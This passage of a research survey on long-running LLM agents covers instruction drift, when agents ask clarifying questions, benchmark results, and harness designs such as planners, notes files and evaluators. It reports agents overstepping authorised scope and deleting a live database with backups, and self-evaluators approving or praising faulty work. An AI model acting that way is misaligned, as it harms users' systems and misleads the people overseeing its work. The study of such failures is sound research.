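The trading and coding experiments give the agent two opposed options and repeatedly present arguments for the wrong one. By contrast, a user who wants three tests fixed usually also wants readable code, no new faults and a result by the afternoon, and these aims conflict only occasionally. An agent can give one of them too much weight without abandoning any. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as the gradual result of steps that each look plausible, which makes it hard to catch while it is happening.

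An agent can also stop pursuing its goal during a long run when no other goal is competing with it. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, reports that in a test called Vending-Bench, capable models made a profit from a simulated vending-machine business in most runs. But every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures weren't clearly linked to how full the model's context was.

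In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. In 38.3% of these episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, for example by turning a small database change into a full migration. The share was 49.5% for agents used from a command line, where developers tend to hand over larger jobs, and 32.3% for those in code editors.

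Lost context accounted for only 4.3% of all episodes. The most common cause was that the agent received a clear instruction and didn't follow it. A language model assigned these causes. It agreed with human experts on the cause 72% of the time, and couldn't identify a cause in over a quarter of episodes. The study also doesn't distinguish agents that drifted, following an instruction at first and then stopping, from agents that ignored it from the start.

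These episodes became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved agents violating instructions. This is what one would expect if agents were improving faster at writing code than at following instructions.

*SWE-chat* (2026), which grouped users of coding agents by behaviour, found that the most common type keeps a stable goal during a session and corrects the agent's work in detail. For these users, an agent that takes on extra work is usually a nuisance.

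Agents do some of that extra work because users haven't stated the limits of a request. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each carried out 128 requests, and 13, 54 and 24 of them respectively ended with changes beyond what the user had authorised. When the researchers added a statement of what each request covered, no run ended with such changes. The agents had kept to their objective but guessed its limits without asking.

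## When should an agent ask before it acts?

Many of the coding agents that went beyond their authorisation could have asked the user first. But most requests leave something out, and not every missing detail is worth asking about.

### The cost of guessing and the cost of asking

An agent should ask when the expected cost of a wrong guess is greater than the cost of interrupting someone:

p × L > c

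p is the chance that the guess is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong guess, and c is the loss from asking.

Suppose a user types "Fix the failing tests", and the agent estimates a 20% chance that the tests are out of date and the code is right. Undoing the wrong change would take an hour, and answering a question would take the user five minutes. Guessing would lose 12 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. Now suppose the agent is unsure what to call a new function, with the same 20% chance of guessing wrong, but renaming the function would take only five minutes. Guessing would lose one minute on average, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

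This calculation assumes that the answer will prevent the mistake. If a vague question has only a one-in-three chance of preventing it, asking saves four minutes of expected rework in the first case and isn't worthwhile.

The harm from asking, or from making a mistake, is also hard to measure in minutes. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question breaks the user's concentration and holds up the work until a reply comes, and that too many questions erode trust. If the user is asleep, a five-minute question can delay the work overnight. But some mistakes can't be undone. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS in which an agent, reportedly working on a test system, deleted the live database and its backups. When a mistake could do that much damage, even a small chance of it justifies asking.

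### Asking, assuming and not noticing

An agent that notices a gap can also state an assumption and proceed. The user can read a note like "I took the tests to be correct" in a few seconds and catch a wrong guess, though usually after the work is done. An agent that doesn't notice the gap also makes an assumption, but the user can't see it.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted all three behaviours in deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They first studied how three junior researchers reworded questions after a disappointing answer. Then they removed the same kinds of detail (scope, technical terms and preferences) from benchmark questions. The table shows what agents did with questions from one benchmark, ResearchQA, with all these details removed.

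| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Agents stated assumptions more often on another benchmark, where DR Tulu did so in 51% of runs, but asking was rare everywhere.

Judged against the original questions, the ResearchQA answers scored 60% to 65% lower, but the citations the researchers could check supported the agents' claims about as often as before. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question no longer mentioned the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about coughing up blood instead, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

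Reports that stated assumptions lost more points than those that didn't in three of four conditions. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because agents state assumptions mainly when the gap in the question is serious. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. Showing no awareness of a gap isn't always a mistake. DR Tulu's answer to a question about eczema still got full marks when "moderate-to-severe" was deleted from the question.

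### More questions or better ones?

Pu and colleagues removed information from long tasks in three benchmarks and ran agents on the incomplete versions to separate harmless omissions from serious ones. They kept 285 variants and discarded those that had become a different, valid task. An omission was critical if every attempt failed, and benign if the agents reliably filled the gap themselves. Variants whose results differed from run to run fell in between.

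The researchers then gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. The results are for 100 variants from MCP-Atlas, and a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Runs with a question | Solved without the tool | Solved with it | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
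| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in 11% and gained nothing. The rate of asking alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent asks too much or too little.

Agents adjust how many questions they ask when told how disruptive an interruption would be. Across 300 MCP-Atlas runs, Sonnet asked 124 questions when its instructions described the user as very busy, 186 when they left this out, and 266 when they described the user as waiting to answer. Its average score for partial progress rose by 6.6 points with the increase from 124 to 186 questions, but by only 2.3 points with the next 80.

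HiL-Bench, from the company Scale AI, penalises both needless questions and missed ones. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 software and database tasks and put three to five gaps in each, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick. A simulated colleague answers only questions that target one of these gaps. The score combines precision, the share of questions that hit a gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

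Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and clears up four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%.

When the benchmark came out in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of four models on the database tasks. It solved 90.7% of them when it had all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask. On the software tasks, it fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. GPT-5.3-Codex failed differently. On the database tasks, over half of its questions were about information that was missing, but it asked about only 14% of the missing pieces. These drops in success rate overstate how badly the models ask, because an agent that gets three of four missing pieces still fails the task.

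Those results are now out of date. In December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder at 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, apparently the share of tasks solved. The test conditions may also have changed, since Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% there but averaged about 24% in the paper, though that difference is too small to explain the rise. A newer version doesn't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3% and the older Opus 4.7 scored 41.7%, although their margins of error overlap.

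Needless questions don't lower the share of tasks solved. Every task also lacks some information, and the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available. The leaderboard therefore shows that the best models now find most of the missing information when they have reason to look, but not whether they would refrain from asking questions when nothing is missing.

### When is an answer worth most?

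A question costs the user about the same whenever it comes, but the answer usually loses value as the agent builds on its guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If getting that information at the start would have added 40 percentage points to the chance of success, and three-quarters of the actions since then depended on it, getting it now can add at most 10 points.

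To measure the effect, the researchers removed the option to ask and supplied the missing information at set points in each run. They tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 84 of Pu and colleagues' variants. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied 10% of the way in | 50% | 90% | Supplied at the start |
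|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

A goal is what the agent should produce, an input is something like the right file, and a constraint is a rule or threshold it should respect. On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early helped almost as much as having it from the start, but learning it halfway through helped very little. Learning a missing input helped less, and the benefit declined more gradually the later the agent learned it.

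On SWE-Bench Pro, answers helped even when they came 90% of the way through a run, so Gulati and colleagues' own results don't support their conclusion that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none. The results probably differ from those on MCP-Atlas because an agent can rewrite code it got wrong, whereas MCP-Atlas runs last only 6 to 20 actions, so a few calls to the wrong tools use up much of the run. The steep decline for goals also rests on just 18 model-task pairs. In a third benchmark, a simulated software company, agents failed so often that the timing of answers made little difference.

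Many gaps aren't visible at the start, so an agent can't ask about everything then, even though that would be simplest. Trinh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks and ask questions without looking at the databases. Its questions covered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. An agent can check the goal before it begins, but it may need to explore before it knows what else to ask.

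Gulati and colleagues let agents choose whether and when to ask in 300 runs at the simulated company, and none asked that early. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, with its first question 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet succeeded in 11% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although GPT-5.2 asked earlier and more often. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute Sonnet's higher success rate to its questions.

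### Which omissions do agents notice?

Agents are most likely to ask about information they can't continue without. They rarely ask about unstated limits on what they may do, because they can keep working without knowing them.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the goal, context or constraints of 48 tasks ambiguous or left them out. It ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total, and scored separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the original rules.

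| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When agents weren't told the constraints, they finished just as often but almost always broke a rule. This is partly a result of the design, which holds agents to rules they were never given and offers them tools that break those rules. The drop when constraints were only ambiguous is more informative, because the agents then had some sign that a limit existed.

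Agents received no replies in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have achieved. For each run that contained a question, they substituted the same system's results on the complete task. Overall success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern in operations work, such as deleting old code branches or restarting services. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. Five combinations of model and harness ran every version without human approval.

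Agents asked more often as the target became less certain. When the target is vague, the question to ask is obvious. For example, an agent that sees three old branches can ask which one to delete. Even so, agents often guessed. When they acted on the least precise instructions, they hit a wrong target 75.1% of the time, compared with 9.6% when the instructions named the target exactly.

The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, and they didn't consistently ask more often about the shared ones. This is like ignoring L in the ask-or-act calculation. An agent that weighed L would ask far more readily before deleting something from a live system than from a test copy. (The overstepping rates in the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, cover only runs in which agents acted. Across all runs, the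 rates were 27% to 46%.) The models were small or inexpensive, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models might give the possible damage more weight.

### How much does the harness change the rate of asking?

The same model can ask three times as often in one harness as in another. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a dry run. They suspect that Codex's dedicated tool for asking makes it easier. The model matters too. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses that ran it (38.3% and 44.5%), while DeepSeek-V4 almost never asked.

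In *AM-Bench*, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks, while the other three harnesses averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%. The rate of asking varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, mostly because of NullClaw.

Giving an agent a tool for asking questions doesn't always get it to ask. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial harnesses and found that agents made little use of the built-in question tools. The researchers then added a second tool and much stronger instructions, including a warning that the agent would fail if it didn't ask. GPT-5.5 in Codex went from solving 7% of tasks to 53%. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code went only from 3% to 15%, even with the instructions that worked best for it. It responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code than to orders to ask.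 Both instructions suit a benchmark in which every task is missing information, but in ordinary work, an agent that may not infer anything from the code would ask many questions that it could have answered by reading it.

### Training the decision to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used HiL-Bench to train Qwen3-32B. The model received 0.3 points for each question that identified a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a further reward for the share of gaps it had found. It learned to ask better questions and succeeded more often. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, though the researchers tested only 30 tasks of each kind.

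Leaving aside the final reward, these rewards favor asking a question whenever it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap. This fixed threshold works in HiL-Bench, where any unresolved gap makes the task fail. Elsewhere, the same threshold would apply to both naming a function and deleting a database.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a question for improving the result. In its example, an agent has to choose between two flights with the same airline but different arrival times. Asking when the user has to arrive could settle the choice, while asking which airline they prefer would reveal a preference that doesn't affect it.

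To tell such questions apart, CLEAT stops at one point in a conversation and continues from there several times. In some continuations the agent first asks a particular question, and in the others it carries on as it would have anyway, which may include questions of its own. The value of the question is the difference between the average results:

value of asking = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

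Suppose the agent books the right flight in three of five continuations when it carries on, and in all five when it first asks about the arrival time. That question is worth 0.4. If asking about the airline also leads to three correct bookings in five, it is worth nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

CLEAT uses the results to train two models. A small controller learns to predict the value of each possible question. In use, it asks the user the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. The agent learns to choose questions and act on the answers. CLEAT keeps measuring during training because the value of a question changes as the agent improves. Asking becomes more useful as the agent gets better at using answers, and less useful as it gets better at managing alone. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller partway through training, average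 scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

CLEAT had the best average in all ten tests with the small Qwen3-4B model. In a travel-planning test, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% for the untrained model. On a set of complete and incomplete instructions, it correctly judged whether to ask 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5%. Several other leads were too small to mean much.

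In one comparison, the researchers guided part of the training by how much an answer would reveal about the user, instead of by how much it would improve the result. In two of six tests, the agent then did worse than with no guidance, possibly because informative questions used up turns it needed for the work.

CLEAT chooses from a fixed menu of questions, and its users are simulated because a real person can't live through the same moment five times, with a different question each time. It also penalizes interruptions only where the benchmark does. Where there is no penalty, the controller will interrupt someone for any improvement it predicts, however small.

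## Which designs and training methods keep agents on course?

CLEAT trains only the decision whether to ask. Other remedies change where an agent keeps its plan, who may revise it, who checks that the work is done, or what training rewards. Most require extra model calls or training, and some stop being useful when a better model arrives.

### Keeping the plan in a file

When an agent's context fills up and the harness summarises it, the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out, as happened to the company rules in Chen's experiments. Information saved in a file on disk is not lost this way.

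Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, from November 2025, describes one way to use such files. When a user asks for something large, such as a copy of the chat program Slack, an agent that runs only once turns the request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. It also creates a progress file, a set-up script and a Git repository, which records every change to the code. Each later session starts with an empty context, reads the progress file and the Git history, does a limited piece of work and updates the notes. According to a conference summary from AI Engineer (2026), the team stored the feature list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

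OpenAI's engineers reached a similar design. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a product of about a million lines of code, all written by Codex. For complex work, the agents keep a plan in the repository with a log of progress and decisions. The team first put all its guidance into one large instruction file, but this crowded out the task and soon went out of date. A file of about 100 lines that points to other documents worked better. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but it didn't build the product any other way for comparison.

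Most of the advice in this section comes from experience. The laboratories have published a few measurements, including two in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) and Bonamy and Choi's *Codex as a platform* (2026).

| Change to the harness | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A folder for the agent's notes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 60.4% | 67.2% |
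| Keeping earlier reasoning and summarising the history | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |

The second change also cut the model's output to a sixth of what it had been. But OpenAI made two changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. Neither company gives a margin of error.

The usefulness of notes also depends on the model that writes them. Anthropic had its models play Pokémon with a folder for notes. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town, and its 31 files included two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Claude Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures. Opus 4.6 is a much stronger model in general, so its notes can't explain all of the difference in progress.

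The notes also need updating, and OpenAI runs a separate agent that looks for outdated documents. Another safeguard is to store the full history outside the context, so the harness can fetch earlier events if a summary omits something important. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes such a system and reports that it starts work faster, but gives no figures on whether agents complete more tasks.

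### A separate planner

A design can also assign planning to a separate model. This planner turns a request into a few broad steps, and a second model, the actor, turns each step into clicks and typing. If the user writes "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the planner might tell the actor to open the list of contributors, then find the top one and follow them. Designers hope that neither model will have to keep track of both the strategy and the details of a web page.

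Language models get little practice at writing plans of this kind. A strong model can't simply invent good examples either, because it doesn't know how a particular website works. Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-and-Act*, therefore worked backwards from successful runs:

1. An agent attempted tasks on the websites, and another model kept only the runs it judged successful.
2. GPT-4o read each of these runs and wrote a plan that would have led to it, matching every step of the plan to particular actions.
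3. A successful run yields about eight examples for training an actor but only one plan. GPT-4o therefore wrote 10,000 more requests with plans, modelled on the first ones, and another 5,000 aimed at the kinds of task the planner was failing.

Llama-3.3-70B filled both roles. The test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 website tasks.

| Planner | Success with untrained actor | Success with trained actor |
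|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained, plans once | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Trained, replans after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |

An untrained planner made the trained actor considerably worse, probably because its plans didn't fit the websites. A trained planner more than quadrupled the success rate of an untrained actor. Replanning helped partly because the planner could add what the actor had just found, such as the name of the top contributor, so the plan also served as notes.

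Paglieri and colleagues found that an untrained model lost most of the benefit of planning when it planned at every step. Training may explain the difference, since their formula predicts that frequent planning does less harm when the plans are good, but the tasks were also very different.

When both models also wrote out their reasoning, success rose to 57.6%. A Llama model trained by reinforcement learning, with no separate planner, had already reached 49.1%, so the full system completed about 14 more of the 165 tasks. It calls the planner after every action, which Erdogan and colleagues admit is slow. They suggest letting the actor decide when it needs a new plan.

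### When the planner and the actor disagree

An actor that is allowed to question the plan needs a way to notice that the plan is wrong. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the planner and the actor each report the same few facts about the current state in a fixed format. In Sokoban, for example, both report what is in each square next to the player.

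The two reports often conflicted, even when the same model filled both roles and saw the same picture in each. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and actor, they conflicted at 41.6% of handoffs in Sokoban and MiniGrid, a set of tasks on small grids. At least one conflict occurred in 85% of the failed runs analysed, but this is weak evidence that conflicts cause failure. At a rate of 41.6%, a run with five independent handoffs would contain a conflict 93% of the time, whether or not it succeeded.

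A direct test gives better evidence that misreading the state does harm. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol subgoals that were impossible from the current position, it sent only 0.4% of them back to the planner. It sent back 94.5% when the researchers added the relevant facts about the position, supplied by Claude Opus 5. Random facts in the same format made no difference.

ConPAct compares the two reports at each handoff. If they conflict, the harness pauses all actions and shows both models the disputed facts, without indicating which report is right. The actor can withdraw its move and request a new subgoal, and the planner can keep or change the old one. They have up to three rounds to agree.

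In one Sokoban position, the planner wants the player to go left and then up, to stand on the left side of a box. The disagreement goes as follows:

1. The planner reports that the box is directly above the player and that the square to the right is clear.
2. The actor reports clear floor above and a wall to the right. It proposes moving up to get a better view.
3. The harness detects both conflicts and pauses the game.
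4. The actor looks at the picture again, sees the box above the player, and withdraws its move.
5. The planner confirms its reading and repeats the subgoal.
6. The actor moves left, then up, and reports that the box is now on its right.

Without the check, the actor moved up and pushed the box against the wall.

The table shows average success rates for two versions of GPT-5.6, of which Sol is the stronger.

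| Set-up | Sokoban | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | 83.8% | 54.5% |
| Sol plans and Sol acts | 79.4% | 53.1% |
| The same with ConPAct | 92.1% | 62.6% |
| Sol plans and Terra acts | 75.1% | 38.6% |
| The same with ConPAct | 86.6% | 54.4% |

The paper's abstract highlights the rise from 38.6% to 54.4%, but this only brings the pair level with Sol working alone. Two copies of Sol sharing the work did slightly worse than one until ConPAct reconciled them. A mixed pair could still make sense if the weaker model were much cheaper.

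Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. When Li and colleagues had two copies of Sol generate new replies after each conflict, without telling them what the conflict was, success was only 81.1% in Sokoban and 56.0% in MiniGrid. But in OSWorld, which has 361 tasks in ordinary desktop software, ConPAct beat the better of the two methods it was compared with by at most one percentage point. ConPAct may help mainly in tasks where misreading a single square can ruin a run.

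Discussion can also lead two models to agree on something false. In one test with a pair of small Qwen models trained to discuss their conflicts, it increased correct agreement by 5.1 percentage points and shared errors by 2.8 points. Across the four game environments, ConPAct produced about 36% more output tokens per run than an ordinary planner and actor, though some runs lacked token counts.

### Who checks that the work is done?

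Agents are poor judges of their own work. In a March 2026 report on building applications with Claude, an engineer at Anthropic writes that agents confidently praised obviously mediocre results. So the engineer had a separate agent, the evaluator, open the finished program in a browser and use it as a customer would. Before each stage, the building agent and the evaluator agreed on written criteria for what would count as done. The level editor stage had 27 criteria.

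The engineer asked for a program for making retro video games, once from a single agent and once from the full harness. The single agent's program looked right, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game, although a wall too high to jump blocked one level. The harness cost more than 20 times as much. Each was run only once, and the person who designed the harness judged the results. The harness's planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution.

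A separate evaluator can still be too lenient. Early versions found genuine faults, then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. The engineer had to read the logs and correct the instructions several times, and the evaluator still missed faults in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

Larger projects use judges too. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes an experiment at the software company Cursor in which planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The agents wrote over a million lines of code, but that total is weak evidence of how often the judge was right.

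Controlled comparisons are rare. Li and colleagues tested self-review, in which one model drafts a move, criticises it and revises it before acting. With Sol, success rose from 83.8% to 86.5% in Sokoban but fell from 54.5% to 51.2% in MiniGrid. With Terra, it fell slightly in Sokoban and rose from 31.4% to 47.4% in MiniGrid. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, likewise reports that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence. Shen and colleagues found a small gain on WebArena from a second check of finished work. An evaluator that runs the finished program at least gets evidence the builder didn't have.

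### Setting the amount of effort

Changing the effort setting is the simplest remedy because it needs no new design. The best controlled evidence is still from Zeng and colleagues, who found that Kimi K3's success rose from low to high effort and then levelled off, while the cost kept rising.

Changing the model can matter more than changing the effort setting. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* reports that Fable 5 at lower effort often matched earlier models at their highest. According to the model's system card, quoted by Digital Applied (2026), Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other model at any setting on the coding test FrontierCode. Both results come from the developer's own tests. They compare different models, so they don't show how much effort helps any one model, but they are a reason to retest the lower settings whenever the model changes.

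### When reasoning narrows what an agent tries

Reinforcement learning rewards successful actions, so an agent can learn only from actions it has tried. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, argue that reasoning before each action makes an agent try fewer different actions. For example, once an agent has written that it needs to go to the fridge, it will almost certainly go there.

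They measure this with entropy, which is higher when a choice is less predictable:

H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a, and the sum covers all possible actions. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open the fridge or the cabinet. The entropy is 1 bit. If it reasons first and is then 95% likely to choose the fridge, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. (These numbers are invented, and the paper averages over the tokens of an action instead of whole actions.)

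During training on the household game ALFWorld, entropy was generally lower after the agent reasoned. The agent may still explore just as much, because different reasoning on the next attempt could lead it to another action. Schmied and colleagues even found that written reasoning made an untrained Gemma model try more buttons.

Zhang and Zhang's method, ActRe (Act-before-Reasoning), has two stages. In the first, the agent chooses an action and then writes reasoning to justify it. The researchers also add randomness at the words where actions diverge, such as the name of the object to pick up. In the second, the agent goes back to reasoning before it acts, as it will in use.

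The tests of ActRe used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The comparison method, GRPO, runs the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reasoning first | 73% | 78% | 57% | 65% |
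| GRPO with more randomness throughout | 75% | 80% | 56% | 63% |
| ActRe | 83% | 86% | 64% | 69% |
| GRPO, no reasoning at all | 84% | 87% | 63% | 73% |

ActRe clearly beat ordinary GRPO, and adding randomness everywhere hardly helped. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the smaller model's ALFWorld score fell back to 73%. But dropping the reasoning altogether worked about as well as ActRe (last row, from a separate set of results in the same paper), and ActRe requires a second stage of training. Zhang and Zhang keep the reasoning because they expect it to make agents more robust and to help on unfamiliar tasks, but they don't compare the two approaches on such tasks. The models are also very small by 2026 standards, and a larger model may lose more without reasoning.

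### Which decisions deserve the credit?

GRPO has another weakness in long tasks, which ActRe leaves in place. It gives every action in a run the same credit:

A = (R − μ) ÷ σ

R is the result of the run, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the results in its group. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the other six score 0. Every action in the successful runs, including any pointless detour, gets a credit of about +1.7. Every action in the failed runs gets about −0.6, even if nineteen good steps came before one bad one.

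If all eight attempts in a group fail, none is better than average and the agent learns nothing from them. For a task that the agent completes 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups. In their survey, Chen and colleagues identify the same problem throughout research on long tasks. The final result becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers increasingly score individual steps.

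CLEAT evaluates a question by continuing from the same moment with and without it. The method is accurate but uses a lot of compute. Testing two options at every step of a 200-step task, with five continuations each, would take 2,000 partial runs.

Li and colleagues choose training examples with a filter that needs fewer resources. They keep individual replies in which the planner's and actor's reports of the state agree, even if the run failed. They leave earlier contradictory replies in the context to show the model how the disagreement arose, but don't train it to produce them. Trained this way, Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded in 39.7% of MiniGrid tasks, compared with 29.1% for the best rival method using a similar amount of training text.

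Agreement between the two roles doesn't guarantee a good decision, because a mistake they share passes the filter. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that if researchers train and evaluate agents using the same assumptions about what counts as progress, an agent's scores can rise without its work getting better.

### Which gains fade as models improve?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit. Anthropic's engineers called this "context anxiety" and changed the harness to clear the context and start a fresh agent from written notes. The behavior had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, so the resets were no longer useful.

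When Opus 4.6 arrived, the engineer who had built the evaluator also stopped dividing the work into stages. The builder still worked coherently for more than two hours on a music program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator, now used only after the builder had finished, still found faults, including a record button that didn't record anything. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only for work that the current model can't do reliably by itself. The other experiments fit this view. The written plan in Fan and colleagues' harness significantly helped only the smallest model, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better alone than when split into a planner and an actor without ConPAct.

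Some remedies become more useful with better models. Anthropic let three models summarise their own context during BrowseComp, a difficult web search test. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% whatever its budget for this. Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%, although newer models are presumably also better at searching.

A remedy first built into the harness can also be trained into the model. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who says the company trains its Codex models inside the Codex harness, so summarising and repeated checking become part of how the models work. Part of the harness may then look unnecessary because the model has learned to do the same thing.

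It is hard to tell in advance which parts of a harness a new model still needs. The Anthropic engineer first cut most of the harness at once, which made the results worse without showing which part had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time.

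## How do agents compare with people on everyday and paid work?

Most of the experiments so far compare agents with other agents. Anyone deciding whether to hand a job to an agent also needs to know how well a competent person would do it, because a 60% success rate could be poor or excellent by comparison. A fair comparison requires people and agents to do the same tasks with the same materials and grading, but few studies do this.

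### People and agents on the same 16 tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, came closest. Their 16 tasks cover data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Examples include checking attendance records and designing a company's landing page. For each task they hired three people with relevant experience through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They also ran four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. These agents are now more than a year old.

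The researchers wanted to compare how people and agents worked, as well as their results. A program recorded screenshots and each person's mouse and keyboard actions, about 980 per task after cleaning. Software split the recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged related pieces into steps and labelled each step with a goal, such as "apply formatting to data sheet". The agents' trajectories went through the same procedure. A language model matched each person's steps with each agent's, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

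By this measure, people and agents shared 83% of their steps, nearly always in the same order. But the steps were broad and often followed from the instructions, since anyone asked to clean, chart and present some data will do roughly those things in that order. At the next level of detail, the agents' steps matched those of people who wrote programs 34.9% of the time, and those of people who didn't 7.1% of the time. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even slides and logos, which people usually made by hand in visual software.

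Agents and people differed more in their results than in their methods. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, but on tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. People charged $24.79 per task on average, while the OpenHands agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude.

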